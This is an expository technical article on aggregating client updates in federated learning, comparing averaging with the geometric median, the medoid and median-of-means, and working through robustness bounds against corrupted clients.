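# Aggregating client updates in federated learning by the geometric median and median-of-means

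## How a server combines client updates, and what corruption does to an average

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay where they were collected, such as on phones or in hospitals. A central server coordinates the training but never receives the data. Each participant, or *client*, trains on its own examples and sends back a vector of numbers, its *update*, and the server merges the updates into a new model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had in mind uses such as keyboards that predict the next word from what people type.

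Servers usually merge client updates by averaging them, but a single bad client can ruin the average. The server can instead use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Statisticians have long used it to limit the effect of outliers. In a related method, median-of-means, the server first averages the updates within groups of clients and then takes the median of the group averages.

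### One round of training

The server starts each round with a model, a long vector $w_t$ of adjustable numbers called parameters. A small network for reading handwritten digits has 199,210 of them.

1. The server picks a random set of clients and sends each of them $w_t$.
2. Each client $k$ improves the model on its own $n_k$ examples. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error rises fastest), moves the parameters a little the opposite way, and repeats. A client with 600 examples that makes five passes in batches of ten takes 300 such steps.
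3. Each client sends its new parameters $w^k_{t+1}$ to the server.
4. The server averages them, giving each client a weight proportional to its data: $w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w^k_{t+1}$, where $n$ is the number of examples that the chosen clients hold together.

This is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Clients take local steps because communication is the bottleneck. McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less and treated the time spent computing on the phone as negligible. In their experiments, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a scheme in which clients compute one gradient per round.

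McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging separately trained networks works, using two digit-recognition networks, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on the second result, since all clients start each round from the same $w_t$.

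### Sending gradients or sending parameters

Some systems have clients send a gradient, others a full set of parameters. If each client takes just one step, using all its data, the choice makes no difference. Write $g_k$ for client $k$'s gradient at $w_t$ and $\eta$ for the step size:

$$w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} g_k = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,(w_t - \eta g_k).$$

The left side averages the gradients and then takes a step, while on the right side each client takes its own step and the results are averaged. The equality also holds with a geometric median in place of the average, because shifting and rescaling all the updates shifts and rescales their median in the same way.

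The equivalence fails from the second local step on. By then the clients have different parameters, and each computes its next gradient at its own parameters, so its final parameters depend on gradients from a series of different points.

A theorem about noisy gradients that are all computed at the same point does not automatically carry over to parameters after 300 steps. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) analysed median-of-means for clients that send one gradient per round. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) proposed RFA, which is FedAvg with an approximate geometric median in place of the average, and its clients send parameters after several steps. Pillutla and colleagues call the two approaches "irreconcilably different", which is too strong for the one-step case but fair for FedAvg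 as people run it in practice.

### How one client controls an average

McMahan and colleagues named corrupted updates as a problem for real deployments and left them out of scope. A year later Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, showed in one line how serious the problem is. Suppose the server computes any weighted sum $F = \sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ of the updates $V_1, \dots, V_n$, with no weight equal to zero. Client $n$ wants the result to be some vector $U$. It sends

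$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i V_i\Big),$$

and when the server adds everything up, all the terms except $U$ cancel. With ten equally weighted clients, nine of which send the number 1, the tenth can make the average −5 by sending −59.

The client can make the average exactly $U$ only if it knows what the others sent, but it can do damage without knowing, because a large enough vector moves the average far away whatever the others sent. Giving the client a small weight doesn't prevent this, since the client can scale its vector up to compensate. The server could set $\lambda_n$ to zero, but it would have to know which client is bad.

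Pillutla and colleagues ran a version of this attack in which corrupted clients chose parameters that reversed the sign of the weighted average. FedAvg diverged in every setting they tried except one, a language model with 1% corruption, where the attack occurred in only about 5% of rounds.

So a robust rule cannot be a fixed weighted sum, but avoiding one does not guarantee robustness. Blanchard and colleagues considered a server that picks the submitted update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Two or more clients can defeat this rule by colluding. All but one of them send vectors far from the honest updates, which moves the average of the whole set far away too. The last one submits that average, and the server picks it because the average minimises the sum of squared distances.

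### Counting the corruption

A *corrupted client* is one whose update is arbitrary, whatever the reason. The *corrupted fraction* is the share of clients that are corrupted or, if clients carry weights, their share of the total weight. These two shares can be quite different. Pillutla and colleagues built one of their test problems from Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking role as a client. The 628 roles have 2.2 million training examples in total, with between 90 and 70,600 each. If the server weights clients by their number of examples, the largest role has about 3% of the weight, roughly twenty times its share of the number of clients.

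The standard measure of how much corruption a rule can tolerate is its *breakdown point*, the smallest fraction $k/n$ such that an adversary who can change $k$ of the $n$ values to anything can move the result arbitrarily far. It is $1/n$ for the average and about 1/2 for the ordinary median. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) traces the idea to Hampel's 1968 dissertation.

One half is also the upper limit for any rule whose result shifts by the same vector when that vector is added to every update. Suppose half the updates form one cluster and the other half form an identical cluster very far away. The server cannot tell from the data which cluster is honest. The rule's result must be far from at least one cluster, and that cluster may be the honest one.

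Rules that do not follow the data can have breakdown points above the ceiling. A server that always outputs zero has a breakdown point of 1, and so does a server that shrinks every long update to a fixed maximum length before averaging. The first rule is useless and the second may or may not be good, which is why Davies and Gather consider comparisons of breakdown points useful only among rules that follow the data.

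The breakdown point also gives a weak guarantee. Below it, corruption can move the result only a bounded distance, but that distance may still be large enough to ruin a model.

Corruption is harder to handle when honest clients have different data, because their updates then differ too. These differences in data are called *heterogeneity*. People type differently, for example, so when an update lies far from the rest, the server cannot easily distinguish a broken phone from a person who writes unusually. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2022), the journal version of the RFA work, connects this problem to a known lower bound in statistics. When a fixed fraction of the points are outliers, every rule for estimating the mean has some unavoidable error, which grows with the spread of the honest points.

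### Four levels of corruption

How much a corrupted client can do depends on which steps it can tamper with. The levels below follow Pillutla and colleagues, with their two kinds of data poisoning merged into one.

| Level | What happens on the client | Does RFA's design cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A sensor or a chip fails; nobody intends harm | Yes |
| Poisoned data | Someone alters the training examples, perhaps anew each round after reading the current model; the training program itself runs correctly | Yes |
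| Arbitrary update | The client runs any code it likes in place of training and submits any vector | Yes |
| Byzantine | The client also cheats while server and clients compute the aggregate | No |

A malfunction can do as much damage as an attack. A single flipped bit in a number's exponent can turn an ordinary value into an extremely large one, which makes the average extremely large too.

Poisoned data often do less harm, because the client still produces its update by genuine training. Pillutla and colleagues gave corrupted clients photographic negatives of handwritten characters, or text written backwards. RFA held up better than FedAvg when the model was linear, but the two methods did about equally well on the two neural networks tested. An operator worried only about bad data may therefore gain less from a median than the algebra above implies.

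Authors use the word "Byzantine" differently. For Blanchard and colleagues and for Chen and colleagues, Byzantine clients can collude and know everything, including the other clients' updates and the server's program. Chen and colleagues also let the set of corrupted clients change from round to round. But in both papers the server collects the raw updates and aggregates them by itself, so a client can't cheat any further once it has sent its vector. In the table's terms, these clients are very well-informed attackers who send arbitrary updates.

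The fourth level becomes a separate problem only when clients take part in the aggregation, as they do in RFA. RFA uses secure averaging, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only averages, not individual updates. Each client therefore has to compute its own weight for the next average, and RFA assumes that even corrupted clients do this honestly.

### The median on a line, and why "middle" is ambiguous elsewhere

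Suppose each update is a single number. Four honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a fifth sends a million. The average is about 200,000, while the median is 1.0. If the fifth client sends minus a million instead, the median drops to 0.9. No value it sends can move the median outside the range from 0.9 to 1.0. In general, as long as fewer than half the clients are corrupted, the median lies between the smallest and largest honest values, because at least half of all the values would have to be above the largest honest value to move the median past it.

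The median is also the point with the smallest total distance to the data. If a point has three values to its right and two to its left, moving it slightly to the right shortens three distances and lengthens two by the same amount, so the total falls. The total stops falling when each side has the same number of values. A value a million away therefore pulls on the median as hard as one 0.1 away. The average instead minimises the sum of squared distances, so a value's pull on it grows with distance.

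Vectors have no order from smallest to largest, so "the middle value" needs a new definition. *Multivariate Medians for Image and Shape Analysis* (2019) lists several definitions that agree in one dimension: the middle of the ranking, what remains after removing the extremes, the 50% quantile, the deepest point in the data, and the point that minimises total distance. In higher dimensions, they give different points. According to *Computing the Oja Median in R* (2016), multivariate medians have little in common except that they reduce to the ordinary median in one dimension.

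The simplest multivariate median takes the median of each coordinate separately. Grübel (1996), in *Orthogonalization of multivariate location estimators*, calls it highly robust but objects that it depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, three updates at (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) have the coordinatewise median (0,0,0), which lies outside the triangle they form. Rotating the axes so that one is perpendicular to the triangle moves this median into the triangle's plane. The geometric median is the triangle's centre, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in the original coordinates, however the axes are rotated.

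The deepest point does not depend on the choice of axes, but it can lose much of the robustness. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data that falls on one side of any plane through it. Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, could guarantee a breakdown point of only $1/(d+1)$ in $d$ dimensions, rising to as much as 1/3 for symmetric data. With 199,210 parameters, the general guarantee is 1/199,211, which is too small to be useful.

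The geometric median generalises the last definition on the list. For updates $w_1, \dots, w_m$ with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m$, it is the point $z$ that minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^m \alpha_k \,\lVert z - w_k \rVert,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is ordinary straight-line distance. It need not be one of the updates, and it is unique unless they all lie on one line. With equal weights it reaches the ceiling of one half in any number of dimensions, as Davies and Gather note.

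### What an operator has to decide

Replacing the average with a geometric median raises new decisions and makes some existing ones more important. The first is what to take the median of. Chen and colleagues use group averages, which are less noisy than single updates, but one corrupted client can spoil its whole group's average.

No general formula gives the geometric median, so the server approximates it in steps. This requires choosing how many steps to take and how to avoid dividing by a distance close to zero. Pillutla and colleagues used three steps and a floor of $10^{-6}$ on the distance. The cleanest theorems, however, are about the exact median.

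Whether corrupted clients form a majority depends on both weighting and sampling. If the server weights clients by data, a few large clients can hold more than half the weight. If it samples only a handful of clients per round, an unlucky draw can have a corrupted majority even when most of the population is honest. The privacy protocol limits the choice of solver, because a server that receives only averages has to compute the median using only averages.

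The tests come last, and it matters a great deal who designed each attack and which aggregation rule it targeted. A rule that withstands an attack designed to corrupt an average may still fail against an attacker who knows the server is computing a median.

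## What the geometric median guarantees against a corrupted minority

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the updates. Minsker and Strawn (2023), in *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation*, trace it to Fermat, Torricelli and Weber. It is also called the spatial median, $L_1$ median, Fermat–Weber point and Haldane's median. The clients below all have equal weight, but the same proofs hold for unequal weights if "share of the clients" is replaced with "share of the total weight".

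### Every client pulls equally hard

As on a line, each update $w_k$ pulls on a point $z$ with the same force however far away it is, because moving $z$ a short way straight towards $w_k$ shortens the distance by exactly the length of the move. The total distance is smallest where the pulls cancel:

$$\sum_{k} \frac{w_k - z}{\lVert w_k - z \rVert} = 0.$$

The average solves the same equation without the denominators. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) describe the median's version as "one voter, one vote with a unit force".

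The equation does not apply when $z$ coincides with one of the updates, because that update then has no direction to pull in. In that case, $z$ is the median if the other pulls add up to a vector of length at most 1.

A corrupted client can therefore choose the direction of its pull but not the strength. Moving its update directly away from the median changes none of the pulls, so the median stays the same.

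The median is unique unless all the updates lie on one line. Suppose two points $a$ and $b$ both had the smallest total distance. The distance from their midpoint to any update is at most the average of the distances from $a$ and $b$, and it is strictly less for an update off the line through $a$ and $b$. One such update gives the midpoint a smaller total, which is a contradiction. If all the updates do lie on one line and their number is even, every point between the two middle ones is a median. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also prove that, away from this special case, the median changes continuously with the updates.

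### An example with four honest clients

Suppose four honest clients send $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Their average and their geometric median are both the origin. Minsker and Strawn use the same four points to show how flat the total distance is near its minimum. Moving 0.1 from the origin along an axis raises it only from 4 to about 4.01.

A fifth, corrupted client sends $(M,0)$ for some large $M$. The average moves to $(M/5, 0)$. By symmetry the median stays on the horizontal axis, at some point $(x,0)$. Between $-1$ and $1$ the pulls of the clients at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ cancel. The clients at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ each pull back towards the origin with a horizontal force of $x/\sqrt{1+x^2}$, and the corrupted client pulls outwards with force 1. The forces balance when

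$$\frac{2x}{\sqrt{1+x^2}} = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{1}{\sqrt 3} \approx 0.577.$$

The equation no longer contains $M$, so the corrupted client has the same effect with $M = 10$ as with $M = 10^{30}$. The table shows the effect of placing more corrupted clients at $(M,0)$.

| Corrupted clients | Share of all clients | Average | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $(M/5,\,0)$ | $(0.577,\,0)$ |
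| 2 | 33% | $(M/3,\,0)$ | $(1,\,0)$ |
| 3 | 43% | $(3M/7,\,0)$ | $(1,\,0)$ |
| 4 | 50% | $(M/2,\,0)$ | $(M,\,0)$ |

Two corrupted clients are enough to move the median to the honest update at $(1,0)$, and it stays there when a third joins. The three corrupted clients then pull outwards with force 3, and the other three honest clients pull back with force $1+\sqrt2 \approx 2.41$. The client at $(1,0)$ can offset a net force of up to 1, so the difference of 0.59 does not move the median. With four corrupted clients, the outward force is 4. The honest clients' combined pull is less than 4 at any finite distance, so the median moves out to $(M,0)$.

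How far the median moves also depends on the direction of the corrupted updates. If the three corrupted clients send $(M,M)$ instead, no honest update lies between the origin and their point, and for large $M$ the median ends up near $(0.84, 0.84)$. That is 1.19 from the origin, farther than the same three clients can move it along the axis.

### A bound that ignores where the corrupted updates are

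The same protection holds for any arrangement of updates. Suppose that at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the updates, with $\alpha < 1/2$, lie within a distance $r$ of some point $c$. Then the geometric median $m$ satisfies

$$\lVert m - c \rVert \le C r, \qquad C = \frac{2(1-\alpha)}{1-2\alpha}.$$

The proof compares the total distance from $m$ with the total distance from $c$. Write $D$ for the distance between $m$ and $c$.

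1. An update within $r$ of $c$ is at least $D - r$ from $m$. Going from $c$ to $m$ therefore adds at least $D - 2r$ to its distance.
2. For any other update, going from $c$ to $m$ can reduce the distance by at most $D$, wherever that update lies.
3. Since $m$ has the smallest total, the overall change cannot be positive: $(1-\alpha)(D-2r) - \alpha D \le 0$. Rearranging gives $D \le \frac{2(1-\alpha)}{1-2\alpha}\, r$.

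Chen and colleagues base their analysis of training on this lemma, and Pillutla and colleagues use a weighted form of it. Because the proof only compares total distances, the lemma also holds for an approximate median, with an extra term for the solver's error.

The point $c$ can be anything that helps the analysis, such as the honest clients' average or the true gradient. The fraction $\alpha$ can be larger than the corrupted fraction. If 10% of clients are corrupted and another 15% are honest but unusual, one can set $\alpha = 0.25$ and measure $r$ on the remaining 75%. The constant rises from 2.25 to 3, but if the unusual clients are far enough from $c$, the reduction in $r$ outweighs this increase.

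In *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, Minsker (2013) proved the lemma with this constant and with a much smaller one, $(1-\alpha)/\sqrt{1-2\alpha}$.

| $\alpha$ | $\frac{2(1-\alpha)}{1-2\alpha}$ | $\frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{1-2\alpha}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.25 | 1.006 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.06 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 1.34 |
| 0.49 | 51 | 3.61 |

The proof above gives a larger constant because it uses only the triangle inequality, which holds for any norm. Minsker's smaller constant relies on angles, which Euclidean distance provides but some other norms do not.

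His argument balances forces. Seen from a point at distance $D > r$ from $c$, the direction to any update within $r$ of $c$ differs from the direction to $c$ by an angle whose sine is at most $r/D$. These updates therefore pull towards $c$ with at least $(1-\alpha)\sqrt{1 - r^2/D^2}$ of the total force, and the other updates can pull away with at most $\alpha$. The point can be the median only if $(1-\alpha)\sqrt{1-r^2/D^2} \le \alpha$, and solving for $D$ gives the smaller constant. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reach the same constant with a similar proof.

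Servers in federated learning measure Euclidean distance, so the bounds in the right-hand column apply to an exact median, and they are much tighter. With a quarter of the clients corrupted, the median lies outside the ball containing the honest updates by at most 6% of the ball's radius.

No smaller constant works for every arrangement. For example, a third of the updates could be at $(0.87, 0.5)$, another third at $(0.87, -0.5)$ and a corrupted third far out on the horizontal axis. The honest updates are then all at distance 1 from the origin and the median is at distance 1.155, the value of Minsker's formula for $\alpha = 1/3$. In the four-client example with three corrupted clients, the formula gives a bound of 1.51, but the median reached only 1.19.

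Both constants grow without limit as $\alpha$ approaches one half. *Breakdown points of affine equivariant estimators of multivariate location and covariance matrices* (Lopuhaä and Rousseeuw, 1991) shows that an adversary must control $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor$ of the $n$ updates (half, rounded up) to move their geometric median arbitrarily far. This matches the example, where three corrupted clients out of seven moved the median a bounded distance and four out of eight moved it arbitrarily far.

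### Bounded is not harmless

Shifting the four honest updates half a unit to the right puts them at $(1.5, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0)$, $(0.5, 1)$ and $(0.5, -1)$. Treated as gradients, they have an average of $(0.5, 0)$. A corrupted client far to the left can still move the median by 0.577, to $(-0.077, 0)$. This reverses the direction of the training step, even though only one client in five is corrupted and the lemma still holds.

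Whether this can happen depends on how $r$ compares with the length of the gradient. Early in training, the gradient may be long and the honest clients may roughly agree on it. Near a good model, the gradient is short but the clients still differ. High dimension also increases $r$. If an honest update is off by a typical amount $s$ in each of the 199,210 parameters of the digit-recognition network, its total distance from the true value is about $446s$.

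Pillutla and colleagues use the lemma to bound the training loss. Let $w^*$ be a best possible model, and let $R$ be the distance from $w^*$ to the farthest set of parameters that an honest client sends. Assume that the gradient of the loss changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. Then the loss at the exact median exceeds the minimum by at most $4LR^2/(1-2\alpha)^2$, which is $16LR^2$ for $\alpha = 0.25$. Minsker's constant lowers this to about $0.56LR^2$. Under the same assumption, the farthest honest client's own model can have an excess loss of up to $0.5LR^2$. So even the sharper bound only guarantees that the aggregate is roughly as good as the worst honest client's model, and adding more honest clients does not improve the bound.

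An attacker also doesn't need to send anything that looks suspicious. The amended balance condition implies that a client that submits a point $z$ gets exactly $z$ as the median whenever the other clients' pulls at $z$ sum to a vector of length at most 1. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that a single client can't reach any other points. In the original example, the reachable points extend to 0.577 from the origin along the axes and to about 0.44 along the diagonals. An attacker can therefore submit $(0.5, 0)$ and get it as the median. This update is closer to the honest average than any honest update is, so a filter that discards outliers would remove honest clients first.

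If the honest updates differ mainly along one direction, the reachable region stretches out in that direction, because moving the median along the line towards an update doesn't change that update's pull. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use this to show that a participant can gain by exaggerating. In their setup, a participant who wants the median close to a target can submit either the target itself or something else. For any factor, however large, some arrangement of the other updates lets the dishonest submission bring the median closer to the target than the honest one would, by more than that factor.

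The paper qualifies this result by noting that a large gain requires a target in a very precise place. When there are many participants and their vectors are independent draws from one smooth distribution, the gain cannot exceed a limit that depends on the distribution. This is somewhat reassuring about participants who merely exaggerate, but an attacker who wants to do damage can pick whichever target suits the arrangement of the vectors.

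### Leaving the region the honest clients span

Researchers who study agreement between unreliable computers often use a stricter standard, *convex validity*. It requires the result to lie in the convex hull of the honest inputs, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. The hull of three points, for example, is the triangle with those points as its corners.

The geometric median lies in the convex hull of all the updates, because at any point outside that hull every pull is partly towards it, so the pulls cannot cancel. But this hull includes the corrupted updates, so the median can lie outside the hull of the honest ones. In the four-client example, the honest updates are the corners of a diamond, and the median at $(0.84, 0.84)$ lies well outside it.

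*Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) gives a case with a smaller corrupted share. In it, $t+1$ clients are at $(0,0)$, $t$ at $(1,0)$ and $t$ at $(0,1)$. For large $t$, the geometric median is near $(0.21, 0.21)$. If the clients at $(0,1)$ are corrupted, the convex hull of the honest updates is the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, and the median lies outside it.

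This failure should not count heavily against the median, because no rule can satisfy convex validity at the scale of a neural network. With $d$ parameters and $n$ clients, convex validity is achievable only if fewer than $n/(d+1)$ clients are corrupted. For the digit network, a server would need more than 199,211 clients in a round to tolerate a single corrupted one. The convex hull of a hundred honest updates also spans at most 99 of the 199,210 dimensions, so almost any disturbance moves a point outside it.

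Cambus and colleagues propose a more forgiving yardstick, the smallest ball that encloses all the honest updates. With at most $t$ corrupted clients out of $n$, they prove that the geometric median lies within

$$\frac{2(n-t)}{n-2t}$$

times the ball's radius from its centre. They also give an example with about a third of the clients corrupted in which the median lies 1.0857 radii from the centre, so it can leave the ball itself. Since the honest average is always inside the ball, a result within $c$ radii of the centre is within $c+1$ radii of that average.

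Cambus and colleagues say it is unclear whether their bounds are tight. Their bound for the geometric median is not, because an older lemma by Minsker gives a smaller one. Their factor is the triangle-inequality constant with $\alpha = t/n$, while Minsker's lemma, applied to the same ball, gives $(n-t)/\sqrt{n(n-2t)}$. With a third of the clients corrupted, this lowers the limit from 4 radii to 1.155, close to their own example. The limit cannot go lower in general. Suppose a single honest client at $(-1, 0)$ is added to the arrangement with two honest clusters at $(0.87, \pm 0.5)$. The smallest enclosing ball is then the unit disc, and if the clusters are large, the extra client barely moves the median, which stays about 1.155 from the disc's center.

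Cambus and colleagues designed a rule to be optimal by this measure. They prove that it stays within $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ radii for any honest majority, and they describe the geometric median's guarantee as weaker. With Minsker's sharper constant, the median's guarantee is also below $\sqrt2$ as long as fewer than 41% of clients are corrupted. Their rule also has to examine every subset of $n-t$ clients, and with 100 clients and 25 possible corruptions there are about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ such subsets. An operator who expects a corrupted share well below 40% gives up little by choosing the geometric median.

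### The medoid is a different rule

The *medoid* is the submitted update with the smallest total distance to the others. The geometric median minimises the same sum but doesn't have to be one of the submitted updates. Some software uses the name "geometric median" for the medoid.

The medoid resists a corrupted minority, unlike the rule with squared distances, which two colluding clients can defeat. Cambus and colleagues prove that when $t$ of $n$ clients are corrupted, the medoid lies within $(3n-2t)/(n-2t)$ radii of the centre of the ball containing the honest updates. If a quarter of the clients are corrupted, this bound is 5 radii, while the same kind of proof gives 3 for the geometric median.

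They also show that the medoid can lie more than two radii away, but their example has $t$ corrupted clients out of $2t+1$. The geometric median can also lie more than two radii away when the corrupted fraction is that close to one half, so the example doesn't show a difference between the two rules.

With only the four honest clients, the geometric median is the origin, while the medoid can be any of their four updates, which tie and are each at distance 1 from the origin. If a corrupted client then submits $(0.9, 0)$, that update becomes the medoid because its total distance to the others, 4.69, is the smallest of the five. The geometric median moves no farther than 0.577 from the origin.

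The medoid is one client's update, so it keeps all the noise of that client's data, whereas the geometric median usually blends many updates. With the medoid, the server also sends that client's exact parameters to every participant in the next round, which is undesirable in a system designed for privacy.

An operator can tell which rule a library implements by passing it the four honest updates. A geometric median returns a point at or very near the origin, while a medoid returns one of the four inputs.

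## Deciding whether to average clients in groups first

Median-of-means averages clients' updates in groups before taking the median. This makes the median's inputs less noisy, but one corrupted client can spoil its whole group's average. Whether grouping is worthwhile depends mostly on why the honest updates differ from each other.

### Median-of-means for single numbers

Minsker traces the idea to a book on optimisation by Nemirovski and Yudin. It is a way to estimate the mean of a distribution from $n$ independent draws when extreme values are fairly common. A single extreme draw can move the average a long way. The median of the draws resists this but may not estimate the mean. Suppose nine draws in ten are 0 and one in ten is 10. The mean is 1, but the median is 0. An average of ten draws is 0 with probability 35%, 1 with probability 39% and larger otherwise, so the median of many such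 averages is 1.

Median-of-means splits the $n$ draws into $k$ groups of $b = n/k$. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) gives a short proof that the method works for any distribution with finite variance $\sigma^2$.

1. Each group average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt b$. By Chebyshev's inequality, it lies within $2\sigma/\sqrt b$ of the mean with probability at least 3/4.
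2. The median can lie farther away than that only if at least half of the group averages do.
3. On average at most a quarter of them do. The probability that half or more do is at most $e^{-k/8}$.

With $k = 8\log(1/\delta)$ groups, the error of median-of-means is at most $\sigma\sqrt{32\log(1/\delta)/n}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The plain average has no general guarantee much better than $\sigma/\sqrt{n\delta}$. For a failure probability of one in a hundred, the average has the slightly better guarantee, $10\sigma/\sqrt n$ compared with $12\sigma/\sqrt n$ for median-of-means. For one in a thousand, the guarantees are $32\sigma/\sqrt n$ for the average and $15\sigma/\sqrt n$ for median-of-means, and for one in a million they are $1{,}000\sigma/\sqrt n$ and $21\sigma/\sqrt n$.

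So median-of-means protects against rare, large errors, but for single numbers its standard error is about 25% larger than the average's when $n$ is large and the groups are large enough.

### From numbers to vectors

Minsker replaced the ordinary median with the geometric median. Suppose each of $k$ independent group averages lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true mean with probability at least $1-p$. For any $\alpha$ between $p$ and 1/2, if at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the averages are farther than $\varepsilon$ from the mean, the geometric median lies within $C\varepsilon$ of it, where $C$ is the constant from the previous section. The probability that more than a fraction $\alpha$ are farther away shrinks exponentially with $k$. For example, with 25 groups, $p = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 7/18$, the geometric median lies within $1.3\varepsilon$ of the mean except with a probability of about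 0.07%.

The argument also covers groups that an attacker controls, but each one reduces the number of honest groups that can miss without breaking the guarantee. If 5 of the 25 groups are corrupted, the guaranteed probability of the same accuracy is only about 79%. To raise it again, the server has to accept a larger $\varepsilon$, so that honest groups miss less often.

The coordinate-wise median of the group averages has a smaller error bound than their geometric median when there are few dimensions. For a failure probability of 1%, Minsker's bound for the geometric median becomes the smaller one at about 15,800 dimensions. The digit-recognition network has 199,210 parameters, so the geometric median has the smaller bound there.

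Statisticians know of estimators with better guarantees than the geometric version. Write $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ for the sum of the variances of all coordinates and $\lambda$ for the variance in the noisiest direction. If the data are normally distributed, the plain average has an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

except with probability $\delta$. Lugosi and Mendelson use this as the benchmark. Minsker's bound is a constant times $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma\,\log(1/\delta)/n}$, so the confidence term multiplies the total variance and not just the variance in one direction. If the noise is equally large in all 199,210 directions and $\delta$ is one in a thousand, the benchmark is about 450 in units of $\sqrt{\lambda/n}$. Minsker's bound is about 1,170 in the same units, before its constant.

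*Sub-Gaussian estimators of the mean of a random vector* (2017) closed this gap for every distribution with finite variances. For each candidate point, its estimator finds every point that is at least as close as the candidate to at least half of the group averages. It then picks the candidate for which the farthest of these points is nearest. The estimator is hard to compute, and the guarantee in Lugosi and Mendelson's survey requires $200\log(2/\delta)$ groups, which is over 1,500 for a failure probability of one in a thousand. A server that receives 100 updates per round can't form that many groups.

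Later work made the computation easier. *Mean Estimation with Sub-Gaussian Rates in Polynomial Time* (2018) gave a polynomial-time version, and *Fast Mean Estimation with Sub-Gaussian Rates* (2019) reduced the time to the order of $n^4 + n^2d$ for $n$ vectors with $d$ coordinates. That might be tolerable with 100 clients, but with 10,000 the first term alone is $10^{16}$. Minsker and Strawn knew of no practical implementation that compares with the best algorithms for the geometric median.

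They also showed that the gap is often smaller than the older bound implies. For several broad classes of heavy-tailed distributions, the geometric median of $k$ group averages has an error of at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\lambda k}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-\sqrt k}$. In the example with equal noise in every direction, the first term is 446 and the second is 5 for 25 groups. An operator therefore has little reason to give up the geometric median for a theoretically optimal estimator.

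### Training a model on group averages

Chen and colleagues turned the estimator into a training algorithm. It has $m$ clients, of which at most $q$ are corrupted in any round.

1. Before training starts, the server divides the clients into $k$ groups of $b = m/k$. The groups never change.
2. In each round, the server sends the current model $w_t$ to all clients.
3. Each honest client computes the gradient at $w_t$ on all its own data and sends it back. The corrupted clients send whatever they like.
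4. The server averages the gradients within each group.
5. It computes the geometric median $g_t$ of the $k$ averages.
6. It takes the step $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta g_t$.

With $k=1$ this is ordinary averaging, and with $k=m$ it is the geometric median of the individual gradients.

The attackers have the powers described in the first section and also know the server's random choices. The other assumptions are favourable. The $N$ training examples are independent draws from one distribution, and every client holds the same number of them. Gradients of single examples rarely take extreme values, and the server knows $q$. The expected loss on a new example is strongly convex, which the loss of a neural network is not. Strong convexity means that the loss curves upwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola in every direction, so it has a single lowest point $w^*$.

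Chen and colleagues require

$$2(1+\epsilon)\,q \le k$$

for some fixed $\epsilon > 0$, so that corrupted clients can spoil slightly less than half of the groups even if each is in a different one. Then, with high probability, the distance from the model to $w^*$ shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches the order of $\sqrt{dk/N}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Getting there takes a number of rounds proportional to $\log N$. For their example, a linear regression with standardised data, the constant factor is 0.933, so the part of the distance that training can remove halves about every ten rounds.

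With no corruption, the server can use a single group, and the error is of order $\sqrt{d/N}$. No method can do better in general, even with all the data in one place. With corruption, the server can set the number of groups $k$ a little larger than $2q$, and the error is then of order $\sqrt{dq/N}$. Protecting against $q$ attackers therefore increases the error by a factor of at most about $\sqrt q$.

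The theorem also requires each group to hold at least a constant times $d\log(N/k)$ examples. If 100 clients with 600 images each are split into 20 groups, each group has only 3,000 images, while the digit-recognition network has $d = 199{,}210$ parameters. For models of that size, the theorem is a guide to how the method behaves, but it doesn't guarantee the outcome of a particular training run.

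### Why the bound has to hold for every model at once

Most of the proof combines earlier steps. A group without corrupted clients averages the gradients of $N/k$ examples, so its average is usually within about $\sqrt{dk/N}$ of the true gradient. A few of these groups are farther off by chance. As long as they and the groups with corrupted clients make up less than a fraction $\alpha$ of all groups, the median is within about $C\sqrt{dk/N}$ of the true gradient. A training step along a slightly wrong gradient still brings the model closer to $w^*$ when it is far away. The total error stays bounded over successive rounds because each round also shrinks the errors from earlier rounds.

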